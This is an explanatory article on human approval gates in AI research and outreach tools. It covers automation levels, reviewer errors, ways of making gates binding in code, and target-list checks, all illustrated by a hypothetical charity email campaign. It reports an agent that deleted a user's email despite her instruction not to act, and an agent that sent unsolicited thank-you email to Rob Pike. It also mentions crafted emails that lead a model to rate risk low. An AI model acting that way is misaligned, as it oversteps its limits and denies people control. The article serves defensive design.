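# Human approval gates in AI research and outreach tools

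## What an approval gate is and what it is supposed to do

An approval gate is a point where software must stop until a person accepts, changes or refuses what it proposes. Gates have become a common safeguard in AI tools for research and outreach, which find people to contact, gather facts about them or about a subject, and write and send a message to each one. Such a tool can do weeks of a small office's work in an afternoon, so it can also send a false figure to hundreds of people in that time. Because nobody can reliably recall an email once it has arrived, the gate gives a person a chance to catch mistakes before the tool sends the messages.

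The operator is the person or organisation that runs the tool and sets its goal. The reviewer is the person who makes the decision at the gate. A target is a person or organisation the tool proposes to contact. In a small organisation, the operator and the reviewer may well be the same person.

### The stages of an outreach tool

For example, a hypothetical charity campaigns against the closure of public playgrounds. It wants press coverage before local councils set their budgets, so its tool will email 200 local journalists, each covering a different council area. Each email contains five claims, meaning single statements that can be checked as true or false: that the journalist wrote a particular article about council cuts, how many playgrounds the council ran in 2020, how many it runs now, what it spent on their upkeep last year, and the date of its budget vote. All five claims are different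 in each email, so the campaign contains 1,000 separate claims.

First, a staff member types a goal in ordinary language, and the tool turns it into a plan. An error here affects every later step. If the goal gives the wrong starting year for the closures, all 200 messages will compare the wrong years. A gate here would require the reviewer to accept the tool's restatement of the goal, including who counts as a local journalist and what the tool may offer them.

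The next gate covers the target list. The tool searches newspaper staff pages and bylines and proposes 200 names with addresses. Some of those people may have changed jobs, share a name with somebody else, or have told the charity last year to stop writing to them. A reviewer accepts or removes people before any message is written.

The tool then compiles research notes on each council and each journalist, and extracts the five claims from the notes. Each step can introduce its own errors. A note may come from an outdated web page, or from the page of another council with a similar name. A claim can be false even if the note is accurate, so approving the notes does not check the claims. For example, a council's page may list three playgrounds as shut for repairs until April, and the tool may count them as closures.

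Drafting can introduce errors that checking each claim separately will not find. A paragraph of true statements can mislead, for instance by implying that a council closed its playgrounds to save money when a flood had destroyed them. At the draft gate, the reviewer therefore checks tone and implication as well as fact. At the sending gate, the last before the message reaches its recipient, the reviewer approves the specific message, address and time.

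Follow-up messages are easy to overlook. The tool may answer journalists' questions or send reminders to those who haven't replied. If a journalist asks how many of the closed playgrounds were in the poorest part of town, the tool's answer adds a sixth claim to the five the reviewer approved. Unless a gate also covers replies, the tool sends that claim without review.

The charity could put a gate at every one of these points for every target, but its reviewer would then face about 1,800 decisions before the first reply came in. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in a report on AI agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities. They write that people cannot approve each step as software takes on longer chains of action. They recommend human decisions at defined points, which the organisation chooses according to the risk, reversibility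 and sensitivity of the action. They also cite a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority with four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that the user has set.

By those criteria, emailing a journalist clearly deserves a gate, and gathering research notes may not. But a reviewer who sees the work only at the end has to find a wrong name, a wrong figure and an unfair implication in one reading of a finished message, which gives little indication of which page a figure came from. Earlier gates make each error easier to isolate and fix, though they don't catch errors introduced later.

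### How to describe a gate's performance

Four measures describe how well a gate works. Suppose the reviewer checks 100 of the charity's claims, of which 10 are false. The base rate, the share of items that are wrong before review, is 10%. She stops or corrects 7 of the 10, so her detection rate is 70%. The other 3 are escaped errors, which reach journalists. She also strikes out 9 of the 90 true claims because they look odd, which gives a false alarm rate of 10%.

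The detection rate is a share of the wrong items, while the false alarm rate is a share of the correct ones. When errors are rare, a reviewer with a low false alarm rate can therefore still stop more correct items than wrong ones. The reviewer in the example caught most of the errors and misjudged only one true claim in ten, yet more than half of the 16 claims she stopped were true. A detection rate quoted alone is also not much use, because a reviewer who refused everything would detect every error but leave the charity unable to send any emails.

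A low number of escaped errors doesn't prove careful review, because if the tool rarely makes mistakes, few will escape even when the reviewer approves everything unread. To tell a good reviewer from a good tool, the charity has to know how many errors the tool made.

### Missing an error and accepting one

Errors get past reviewers in at least two ways, and the difference affects what a designer should do about them.

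In the first case, the reviewer doesn't notice the error. The message lists 14 council playgrounds, but there are 11. Nothing on her screen looks wrong, so she moves on without checking the council's website. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call it an omission error when a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

In the second case, she does check the council's website, which lists 11 playgrounds, but she approves the tool's figure of 14 anyway because she thinks it probably found a newer document. This is a commission error, because she follows the machine's wrong suggestion despite having evidence against it.

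Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The second case is the clearest example. The first may be another, if she skipped the check because a machine had supplied the figure, but it may equally be inattention, since people also overlook mistakes in their colleagues' drafts. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs a comparison, such as showing the same false figure to similar reviewers and telling only some of them that it came from a machine.

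Putting a link to the source beside each figure could help a reviewer who would not otherwise have checked the source, but the link does much less for one who has read the source and overruled it.

### Before the action, during a delay, or afterwards

A person can also oversee a tool without a gate. The standard way of setting out the alternatives goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose 1978 report *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* dealt with remotely operated underwater machines. They described ten levels of automation, here in paraphrase:

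| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options. |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow. |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it. |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. |
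| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in ample time to stop it. |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did. |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did only if the person asks. |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did only if it decides that the person should know. |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job, and whether to tell the person. |

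An approval gate is level 5. Level 6 is a right of veto within a time limit, and level 7 is inspection afterwards. In practice, they differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the charity's reviewer falls ill on the morning of the campaign, at level 5 no email is sent, and the charity may miss the budget votes. At level 6 all 200 emails go out when the time limit expires. At level 7 they go out before she is due to look at them. A product that shows an "approve" button but sends the message after an hour without an answer is giving the person a veto.

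Inspecting actions afterwards can be useful even when nobody can undo them. The charity could read the first 20 emails on the evening the tool sends them, and hold the other 180 until someone has approved them. The inspection would come too late to keep errors from reaching the first 20 journalists, but whoever approves the rest at the gate would have a better idea of what the tool's emails are like.

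Current terminology is similar. Bengio and colleagues list "in-the-loop approval checkpoints", which correspond to level 5, and "on-the-loop monitoring", where a person watches the tool work, which is closest to level 6. They also describe how the reviewer's options have changed since 1978. At level 5, the reviewer can only approve an action or withhold approval. Several current platforms offer more options. LangChain, a software framework for building AI agents, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject. Editing is useful for outreach because the reviewer can correct one bad figure without rejecting the whole message. However, she can also introduce a mistake while editing, after the last check.

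A tool can operate at more than one level. The charity might let it gather notes at level 7 and send emails at level 5. Bengio and colleagues favour what they call graduated autonomy, in which an organisation relaxes its approval requirements as the software proves reliable. This is sensible only if the organisation has measured reliability, and a long run of approvals does not measure it if the reviewer was not reading what they approved.

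### An earlier case: one press of the button per text message

Outreach software had people press "send" well before language models wrote the messages. Schools, non-profits and political groups used US peer-to-peer texting platforms to text long lists of people, with a person sending each message individually. The sender could use a prepared script, alter it or write a new one.

Part of the reason lay in telephone law. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls to mobile phones by "autodialer" unless the recipient has consented or there is an emergency. An autodialer is equipment that can store or produce numbers with a random or sequential number generator and dial them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, applies the same restriction to texts. In *P2P Alliance Petition for Clarification* (2020), the FCC's consumer bureau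 ruled that a platform is not an autodialer if it cannot send a text without a person "actively and affirmatively manually dialing each one", regardless of how many messages it sends. The bureau declined to rule on any particular platform because the record did not establish how any of them worked.

Consumer groups had told the bureau that the human part in these systems was "so vanishingly small as to be meaningless". After losing, they asked the full commission to overturn the ruling, arguing in NCLC's *Consumer Groups Application for Review P2P* (2022) that the platforms existed purely to evade the Act. The commission never decided the point, because the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Dismisses Eleven Petitions for Reconsideration* (2026) dismissed the application in May 2026, along with ten other dormant filings, after none of the filers objected.

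The ruling still stands but carries less weight than it did. In Facebook v. Duguid (2021), the Supreme Court tied the definition of an autodialer closely to number generators, a decision that largely overshadowed the texting dispute, according to TCPAWorld's *FCC Dismisses 11 TCPA-related Petitions* (2026). Steptoe's *The Supreme Court Makes Clear That District Courts Are Not Bound* (2025) explains that in June 2025 the Court held that federal district courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act. The following March, ZwillGen's *The Rest is Still Unwritten* (2026) found lower courts still split over FCC interpretations. The question is also back before the FCC, where a petitioner named Joe Shields wants a declaration that a system is an autodialer if it uses a "perfunctory human being" only to click "send" on thousands of texts an hour. Replies are due by 19 October 2026, according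 to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), and the agency had not ruled as of early October.

This law covers telephones, so it does not apply to the charity's emails. The precedent is still useful because the bureau's test depended on whether a person triggered each message. It did not matter whether that person had read the message or would have recognized a false statement in it.

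### The two assumptions behind every gate

A gate that is meant to stop errors needs more than a press of the button. It rests on two assumptions about the reviewer.

An approval gate relies partly on the reviewer's ability to recognise errors. Some errors are visible in the text, such as a message that greets the journalist by the wrong name, but many are not. A reviewer who sees only the draft cannot tell whether "the council runs 14 playgrounds" or "the council runs 11 playgrounds" is correct, however careful she is. She needs the source, enough knowledge to interpret it, and the time to do so 1,000 times if the charity expects her to vouch for every claim.

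An approval gate also depends on the reviewer wanting to stop a harmful action. She may not care much, she may have a deadline that gives her a strong reason to approve, or she may intend the harm. An operator who sets out to mislead 200 journalists, and who is also the reviewer, will approve the false claims because they are the purpose of the campaign. The software will wait for a human decision, as its designers intended, and the emails will still go out. A journalist who receives one can't tell from the message whether the reviewer missed the false claim or wanted it there.

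## How software holds a message until someone approves it

A language model only produces text, so it can't send an email by itself. In an agent (software in which the model chooses the next step), some of that text is a tool call, which gives the name of a function and the values to run it with. The charity's model might produce the name `send_email`, a journalist's address and a message about playgrounds. An ordinary program then reads the tool call and runs the function. The approval gate belongs in this program, which can hold the email regardless of what the model writes.

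Software companies describe their approval gates in public manuals. These manuals show what the companies offer, but not whether customers use the gates or whether the gates stop errors.

### From proposal to sending

The program compares each tool call with a list of actions that need approval. According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, developers using its framework write the list themselves, and a matching call interrupts the agent before the tool runs. OpenAI's software for developers works in a similar way: the model can call a tool to cancel a customer's order, but the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the cancellation. An agent may pass part of its job to a second agent, so the pause has to cover both. A gate on the first would achieve little if the second could send email freely. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, approval requests from nested agents appear in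 the main run, where the reviewer answers them.

The reviewer may take hours to answer, so the program saves the state of the run, including the conversation so far and the action awaiting approval. It can then shut the agent down and resume from the same point later. LangChain recommends saving the state in a database in production and using the computer's working memory only for testing. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* lists one type of approval that can wait for months or years. Developers may change the model, its instructions or its tools during a wait that long, and the saved run may no longer be compatible with them. OpenAI's *Human in the loop* recommends saving a version marker with each run, so that the program can resume an old request with matching code.

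The reviewer then sees a request containing at least the tool's name and the values to be passed to it, such as an email's address and text. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, security guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that review is a formality if the reviewer sees only the proposed action. AWS recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences, with the key factors highlighted.

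Some displays show only part of the action. In *Human-in-the-Loop Agents*, Perera gives sample code for an agent that answers customers' emails. Perera wrote it for the blog of AgentMail, a company that provides email accounts for agents. The list of waiting replies shows only the first 160 characters of each one, but approving a reply sends all of it. If the charity copied this code, a false figure in the second paragraph of an email would not appear in the list.

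A reviewer in LangChain can approve, edit, reject or respond to an action. The "respond" option is meant for tools that ask the user a question, so the framework passes the reviewer's words to the model as the result of a successful call. If the charity's reviewer used it to type "don't send this, the figure is wrong", the email would not go out, but the model might act as if it had and propose a reminder. A reviewer who needs more information before deciding can instead reject the action and attach her question as feedback, and the model can then make a new proposal.

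When a reviewer edits a tool call, LangChain by default tells the model that a person replaced it. LangChain advises reviewers to keep their changes small, because a heavily edited call may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool several times.

After the reviewer approves, the program should send the email exactly once. If it crashes just after sending, it may have no record of the email and send it again when it restarts. Perera's code therefore attaches a key to each send. When the email service receives the same key again, it returns the earlier result and sends nothing. LangChain documents another cause of duplicates. If a program submits several of the reviewer's answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others can run while their requests still appear to be waiting. Answering those requests again runs the tools a second time.

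In outline, a gate for the charity's emails could work like this:

```
when the model proposes send_email(recipient, text):
    save the request as PENDING, with a deadline
    show the recipient and the full text to the reviewer
    pause the run

when someone answers the request:
    if this person may not approve emails: ignore the answer
    if the deadline has passed: mark the request EXPIRED and stop
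    log the person, the time, the decision and the exact content
    approve:  save fingerprint(recipient, text); mark APPROVED
    edit:     save the new version; keep it PENDING
    reject:   mark REJECTED; pass the reason to the model
    question: pass it to the model; keep the request PENDING

when the sending program picks up an APPROVED request:
    if the deadline has passed: mark the request EXPIRED and stop
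    if fingerprint(recipient, text) differs from the saved one:
        mark the request PENDING and stop
    send once, using the request's own key; mark SENT
```

The fingerprint is a short code that the program computes from the recipient and the text. Changing a single character of either changes the code.

At any moment, each request is in one of these states:

| State | Meaning | What can follow |
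|---|---|---|
| Pending | The program is waiting for the reviewer. | Approved, rejected, expired or cancelled |
| Approved | The reviewer accepted this text for this recipient. | Sent, failed, expired or cancelled; pending again if anything changes |
| Rejected | The reviewer refused. | Nothing; a new proposal starts a new request |
| Expired | The deadline passed before the email went out. | Nothing |
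| Cancelled | The request no longer applies, for example because the journalist has asked the charity to stop writing. | Nothing |
| Failed | The email service refused the message or didn't answer. | Another attempt with the same key |
| Sent | The email service accepted the message. | Nothing |

Commercial tools use similar states. The sales tool described in Adobe's manual *Outbound Workflows* writes to potential customers and marks each drafted reply as pending review, sent, rejected or cancelled.

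### What makes a gate binding

A gate is binding if an email can go out only after the reviewer has approved that text for that recipient. The sequence above achieves this only if the agent has no other way to send email.

The agent must not hold a credential that lets it send email. Programs log in to an email service with a key, which works like a password and can carry limited permissions. AgentMail's *How do I build a human-in-the-loop workflow?* says that a draft is an approval step only if the agent can't send on its own. AgentMail advises giving the agent a key that can create and revise drafts, and reserving permission to send for the approval tool's key. Scheduling a draft also requires permission to send, so the agent can't bypass approval by setting a delivery time. In one AWS design, the approval application likewise holds the credentials and passes on the reviewer's decision.

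The operator also has to close any other routes the agent could use to send messages. If the charity's agent can also use a web browser that is logged in to the office email account, it can write to journalists without using the gated tool. AgentMail also offers a list of permitted recipients, which limits the damage from such gaps, but only for email sent through AgentMail and only if the agent's key can't edit the list.

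The approval also has to apply to the specific content the reviewer saw. Suppose she opens an email at 10:00, the agent revises it at 10:05 and she approves it at 10:10. If the software records only that she approved draft 57, it will send text she has never seen. The fingerprint prevents this, because the revised text no longer matches it. Perera's code sends approved drafts by their number, without this check. The risk is small in his example, where the model has no access to the drafts, but larger for an agent whose key lets it revise them.

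His code also shows how a program can check one address and send to another. Before sending a routine reply without review, the program checks that the address in the model's proposal is on a list of known contacts, but it sends the reply to whoever wrote the original email. The model is instructed to address the sender, so the two addresses should match, but the code doesn't enforce this. If a stranger's email got the model to fill in a known customer's address, the reply would pass the check and go to the stranger, unless AgentMail's own list of permitted recipients blocked it.

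Any change to a message after approval should cancel that approval. Perera keeps an edited reply in the queue until someone approves the new version. Adobe locks the sequence of emails once a campaign is running, so a user who wants to change it has to copy the campaign and edit the copy. People already in the original campaign continue to get the emails as approved.

Requests should also expire, and an expired request should count as refused. AWS recommends a time limit after which the system alerts a second reviewer, escalates to management or falls back to a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. The messaging company Customer.io deletes drafts that nobody has sent within 30 days, according to its manual page *Sending behavior options*. Expiry matters for accuracy as much as for security. If the charity's reviewer approves an email in January and it goes out in March, the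 council may have moved its budget vote in the meantime. The time limit should cover approved but unsent emails as well as unanswered requests.

Finally, the log should name the approver. AWS says to record the reviewer's identity, when they received the request and when they answered, the action, the decision, and any escalation. Perera writes that his record stores who approved each reply, but the sample log he prints has no field for a name. It also shows that a reply was edited but doesn't include the model's original wording. If the charity kept a log like this and sent out a false figure, it could not tell whether the model or the reviewer had introduced the error, or which of two colleagues had approved the message.

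### When the gate is only an instruction

An operator can also write "ask me before you send anything" in the model's instructions and treat that as a gate. The model may follow this instruction for weeks, but if it then produces a tool call to send a message without approval, no code blocks the call.

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran into this problem in February 2026 while using OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts on X reproduced in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent began deleting her email anyway, hundreds of messages by Windows Central's account. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her ordering it to stop by instant message.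 She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, where she shut down its processes.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she had tested the agent on a small practice inbox, then released it on her whole inbox with the same safeguard. She said the real inbox was too big for the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. When the window fills up, the software condenses earlier material to make room, which developers call compaction. She believed that her instruction had been lost during compaction. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, considered this almost bound to happen eventually, because she had given the instruction in the chat, alongside everything else the agent had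 to process.

However, the diagnosis is her own, and the press reports are based on her posts. She had also deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but acknowledged she might have missed one.

Which explanation is right makes little difference to someone designing a gate. Yan (2026) cites the case in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit. If Yue had given the agent access to read messages but not delete them, it could not have deleted her email even after losing her instruction. After the incident, the agent saved her rule to its memory. This may protect the rule from compaction, but the rule is still an instruction, and the agent could still delete her email.

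Her messages telling it to stop were instructions too. Nylas, a company that connects software to email accounts, puts the stop control in code instead in its guide *Autonomous email agent*. Before sending each email, the program checks a switch that the operator keeps outside the agent, then the list of permitted recipients, then a limit on the number of emails. With the switch on, the agent can read mail but can't send it. Nylas claims an operator can halt sending this way in under 10 seconds.

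### How much one approval covers

An approval can cover one email or thousands. Suppose the charity wants to send each of its 200 journalists an email and two reminders, 600 messages in all. The number of decisions depends on the unit of approval:

| Unit of approval | Decisions | What the reviewer may approve without reading |
|---|---|---|
| Each message | 600 | Nothing, if the screen shows the full text |
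| Each journalist, with all three messages | 200 | Reminders that she doesn't open |
| Batches of 20 journalists | 10 | Any message in the batch that she doesn't open |
| Template for each of the three messages | 3 | Everything the model adds for a particular journalist |
| Whole campaign | 1 | Every message |

In Adobe's tool, a reviewer approves all of a person's emails at once. The model writes an email for each step of a sequence, and the reviewer can read them all, along with an explanation of the sources and signals behind each one. When she selects a person and clicks "Approve and enroll prospects", she starts the whole sequence. An email with no delay goes out immediately, and the others follow on schedule. The emails appear collapsed, and Adobe advises reviewers to expand and read them before approving. If the charity's reviewer read only the first of the three emails, her click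 would still approve both reminders.

Adobe has a separate approval gate for replies. When a contact answers, the model drafts a response, and only the person responsible for that contact can approve or reject it. The same arrangement would let the charity check the tool's answer to a journalist's follow-up question.

YESS, another outreach tool, asks for a decision on each message. According to *Review Engagements*, its manual for reviewers, declining a message skips only that message, and the sequence goes on to the next step. If the charity's reviewer declined an email because the journalist had moved to another newspaper, she would have to do something more to keep the tool from moving on to the reminder.

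YESS also lets reviewers approve messages in batches by ticking boxes and clicking "Approve Selected". It has a "quick approve" button for messages that look good at a glance. YESS tells users to review carefully before approving in bulk and suggests spending a few seconds on each message, which is not long enough to compare five claims with a council's website.

Software can also apply a decision to the wrong item in a batch. In LangChain's default mode, the program collects all the actions that need review and needs the decisions back in the same order. If the charity's screen sorted the emails by surname and returned the decisions in that order, a rejection could be applied to the wrong email. For new agents, LangChain recommends a newer mode in which each decision carries the identifier of the request it answers.

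Approving a template made more sense before language models wrote the messages. In an ordinary mail merge, the template fixes every word except for a few fields, such as the name and the council, so anyone who has read it knows nearly everything the recipients will read. An AI tool's template may be only a set of instructions for the model, which then writes 200 different emails. As a compromise, Customer.io lets users hold a message as drafts, see how it looks for many different recipients, then send the drafts and set the message to go out automatically in future. The reviewer checks a sample and accepts the rest on that basis. This catches errors that recur from one email to the next, such as an incorrect sign-off, but will usually miss a wrong playground count for one council out of 200.

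A developer can make one approval cover many actions without the reviewer noticing much difference. In OpenAI's *Human in the loop*, an approval normally applies to one tool call, but a setting extends it to every later call to the same tool in that run. With this setting, the charity's reviewer would read and approve an email to one journalist, and the agent could then send any text to the other 199 without further approval.

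### Rules for which items need review

Operators who want people to review only some of the actions need a rule to pick out which ones.

A simple rule is to set the level of approval by type of action. AWS suggests letting agents read information freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applying stricter approval to financial transactions, data deletion and external communications, which would include the charity's emails. AWS also allows standing rules, which let a reviewer approve a pattern of action once so that later actions that fit it can go ahead without review. It recommends that each rule be revocable and limited to a specific command, type of input or resource. For high-risk actions, it recommends either not using standing rules or having the reviewer reconfirm them periodically. The charity might let its tool send a fixed thank-you note to any journalist who replies,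 but a rule that let it send any email to anybody would remove the gate.

Other rules depend on content. Perera's program holds a reply if the recipient isn't a known contact, or if the model flags the reply as going to a new recipient or someone outside the company's contacts, touching a sensitive topic, or making an irreversible promise. The model can't cancel a hold, and Perera describes the policy as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. But the model generates four of the five inputs, so its flags alone determine whether an email to a known contact skips review. AWS warns against relying on a model this way when it reads material from outsiders, because an attacker could write an email that leads the model to rate the risk as low. AWS would use the model's assessment as advice and leave the decision to fixed rules.

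Perera tried the program on three emails. It held the replies to a refund demand and a request for a permanent fee waiver, and let through the answer to an everyday question. AgentMail then blocked that answer because the customer wasn't on the account's list of permitted recipients. Three emails are far too few to estimate how often the model would miss a sensitive topic, but the test shows one control stopping an email that another had allowed.

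Yan built a system that lets people without a software background set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for consequences such as spending money or deleting something. A model first decides which consequences each tool can have, using the tool's name, description and input format. Yan tested it on 100 tools that had not been used to tune the system's instructions, including many deliberately difficult ones. The model agreed with human annotators on the main action for 90% of the tools, and on the complete set of actions for 69%. The labels describe what a tool can do in general, so an email tool gets the same label whether it is about to write to a colleague or to 200 journalists.

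How a system treats actions that no rule covers is just as important. Yan's system asks the user when no rule applies or when the model has low confidence in its label. LangChain pauses only for tools on the developer's list. If the charity's developer added a second email-sending tool and forgot to list it, that tool would run without approval.

A badly written rule can let an action go ahead after a reviewer has rejected it. LangChain lets developers add a condition that decides whether a particular call needs review, and the software checks the condition again after the reviewer has answered. Suppose the charity's tool asks for approval only outside office hours. It proposes an email at 7 a.m. and pauses. The reviewer rejects the email at 10 a.m., when the condition no longer applies, so the software sends it anyway. LangChain warns of this behaviour in its manual and tells developers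 to write conditions that always give the same result for the same call.

### Turning review off for a whole campaign

In some outreach tools, a single setting turns the approval gate on or off. YESS has a "Require Manual Approval" switch for each campaign. The company recommends turning it on for new campaigns, important targets and sensitive subjects, and suggests that users consider turning it off once they have verified the quality of many messages. It says users can also skip approval in cases such as follow-ups and high-volume outreach.

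The software company HubSpot offers a similar choice in its sales agent. According to The Gist Inbound's *How to configure the prospecting agent in HubSpot*, a salesperson can approve each email or let the agent send them automatically. The guide, written by an outside firm, strongly recommends starting with approval. According to HubSpot's *Set up and use the prospecting agent*, users can also choose contacts by hand or write rules that enrol them automatically. If both settings are automatic, nobody chooses the individual recipients or reads the emails before they go out.

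Some tools have had no approval gate. On AppSumo's *Nexuscale AI* (2025), a software marketplace page, a potential customer asked whether he could review the emails before they went out. The founder answered that Nexuscale was a "set-and-forget system" that wrote and sent emails automatically once the user assigned the contacts. He added that several users had asked for a review step, so the product may have changed since.

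A tool that has written many good messages will probably write more, which is the argument for turning review off. This is reasonable for tone and layout, which depend on the same model and instructions each time, but weaker for facts. If the charity's reviewer has checked the playground figures for 50 councils and found them correct, she has some evidence about how reliably the tool reads council websites, but none about whether the 51st council's website is up to date. The same applies to follow-up messages, which can add new claims.

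A switch like this also undoes the other protections. Even if the charity keeps the sending key away from its agent, ties each approval to the exact text and logs every reviewer's name, a colleague in a hurry could still turn the gate off from the settings page. The operator should restrict which people can change the setting, prevent the agent from changing it, and log each change and who made it.

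## Approving who will be contacted

Reviewing the target list is the charity's first chance to keep an email from reaching the wrong person. An accurate, carefully worded email is no use if it goes to somebody who left the newspaper last year. Six kinds of error can affect the list, and code catches some of them better than a person does.

| Target error | Better placed to catch it | What the reviewer needs to see |
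|---|---|---|
| Invented address | Code | The page where the tool found the address |
| Wrong person of the same name | A person, once code has found the candidates | All the candidates side by side, with the evidence for each |
| Outdated role | A person, using dates that code collects | The current employer and the date of the latest article |
| Duplicate contact | Code | The matching entries, and any earlier or waiting messages |
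| Someone who has opted out | Code, which should block the message | The date of the request, and possible matches under other addresses |
| A real person who should not be contacted for this purpose | A person | The reason for choosing this target, any past contact, and how many others will get a similar message |

A model can invent an email address by joining a real name to a newspaper's real domain. The result looks right, so a reviewer is unlikely to spot it. Code can refuse any address that does not appear on a page the tool has opened. This test is stricter than checking that the domain accepts email, which doesn't show whether the mailbox exists or who reads it.

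However, the page may be out of date. PR News, in *What's in a Name*, begged senders to stop writing to editors and reporters who had left years before, and suggested addressing mail to "Editor" when in doubt. A journalist who recently moved from the council beat to sport may still have hundreds of council stories under her name, so the reviewer needs to see her most recent stories.

Code can do most of the checking for duplicates, but comparing email addresses will not find them all. A freelancer who covers three councils could appear on the charity's list three times with different addresses. The code should also flag matching names and phone numbers, so the reviewer can decide whether he gets one email or three.

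The last error in the table needs the most judgment. The University of Minnesota's *Pitching journalists with Muck Rack's The State of Journalism 2026* (2026) reports that 43% of journalists in a 2026 survey by the public relations platform Muck Rack said they rarely got pitches relevant to their beats. Code can count how many articles a journalist has written about playgrounds, but it is less likely to detect that she is in a dispute with the charity.

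### Two journalists with the same name

Suppose the charity needs a journalist who covers Eastmoor, one of its 200 council areas. The tool finds an article about council cuts in the *Eastmoor Gazette* by Helen Marsh. The article gives no email address, so the tool searches for her name. The top result is a staff page at the *Westbrook Herald*, 60 miles away, which lists an email address for a reporter called Helen Marsh. The tool combines the two results and proposes contacting Helen Marsh, who wrote the Eastmoor article, at the *Herald* address.

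Both pages are real and current, and the address works. But Marsh may have moved from one paper to the other, or she may freelance for both. There may also be two Helen Marshes, in which case the charity is about to congratulate one of them on an article the other wrote.

The tool needs evidence that connects the address to the article. Some news organisations print email addresses with their reporters' bylines, and most list newsroom contacts on their websites, according to the University of Minnesota Libraries' *9.18 Journalist Contributors*. In this example, the byline links to an author page on the *Gazette*'s website. That page gives a *Gazette* address and lists stories about Eastmoor from 2021 until three days ago. The *Herald*'s Marsh wrote about business throughout the same period. The overlapping dates make a move unlikely but don't rule out freelancing. The byline link is stronger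 evidence because it shows where to reach the article's author whichever explanation is right.

Other details can point to the wrong person. A shared profession proves little. Science News, in *Getting Facts Straight . . . or the Sarah Woolley Chronicles*, described two unrelated Sarah Woolleys who both studied the neural basis of animal behaviour. A colleague received an email from one and sent a tart reply to the other. CJR's *The Name Game* (2009) recounts how the New York Times illustrated a story about a lobbyist named Paul Magliocchetti with a photograph of a lawyer of the same name. Some newspapers add a home address to distinguish namesakes, but CJR also describes a British paper that printed the wrong address for a convicted man named Paul Newman.

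The approval screen should therefore show both candidates:

| | Proposed target | Other person found |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Helen Marsh | Helen Marsh |
| Role | Local government reporter, *Eastmoor Gazette* | Business reporter, *Westbrook Herald* |
| Source of the address | Author page linked from the article's byline | *Herald* staff page |
| Link to the article on council cuts | Byline leads to this author page | None found |
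| Latest article | Three days ago, on Eastmoor's budget | Yesterday, on a factory sale |
| Past contact with the charity | None | Asked the charity to stop writing in 2025 |

The reviewer can accept the proposed target, choose the other, refuse both or ask for more evidence. If the tool finds nothing linking either address to the article, it should not preselect anyone. The charity could then ask an editor at the newspaper to suggest a suitable reporter, as the writers' organisation PEN America advises.

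Retrieving both profiles probably helps the model as well as the reviewer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a related test in which models had to decide which of two scientists matched an ambiguous description. With only the two names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. With both profiles supplied, six of the eight configurations made no errors in 2,925 questions, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The scientists had different names, so the test didn't cover namesakes, but it suggests that the tool shouldn't rely on what the model remembers about a person.

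Nobody has a good estimate of how often outreach tools pick the wrong person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) reported that their tool researched the wrong person in 4% of cases, even though every participant had supplied an affiliation and a field of work. That rate represents only about two of 51 people, and the models are now old. At the same rate, a tool would pick the wrong person for eight of the charity's 200 journalists.

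Mixing up two people can do more damage than misdirecting an email. In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. Stoddard (2026) reports in *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy* that the First Nation later apologised, saying an AI-assisted search had wrongly linked him to offences. MacIsaac suspects that another man with the same name committed them, according to Blunt's *Canadian Musician Ashley MacIsaac's Concert Cancelled*. He is suing Google for $1.5 million.

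### The thank-you emails to Rob Pike

A list can pass all these identity checks and still include people who should not be emailed. In the AI Village, a project run by the non-profit Sage, AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue goals set by the staff. On 22 December 2025, the staff asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, according to the opening message reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025).

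On Christmas Day, one of the agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text encoding. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the episode from the project's logs. The agent found a real address for Pike in public programming records. About six minutes after reporting this, it had sent him six paragraphs thanking him for his life's work. It then recorded four checks, none of which concerned whether Pike wanted the email: it had clicked "Send", a confirmation had appeared, the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59, and the message was at the top of the sent folder.

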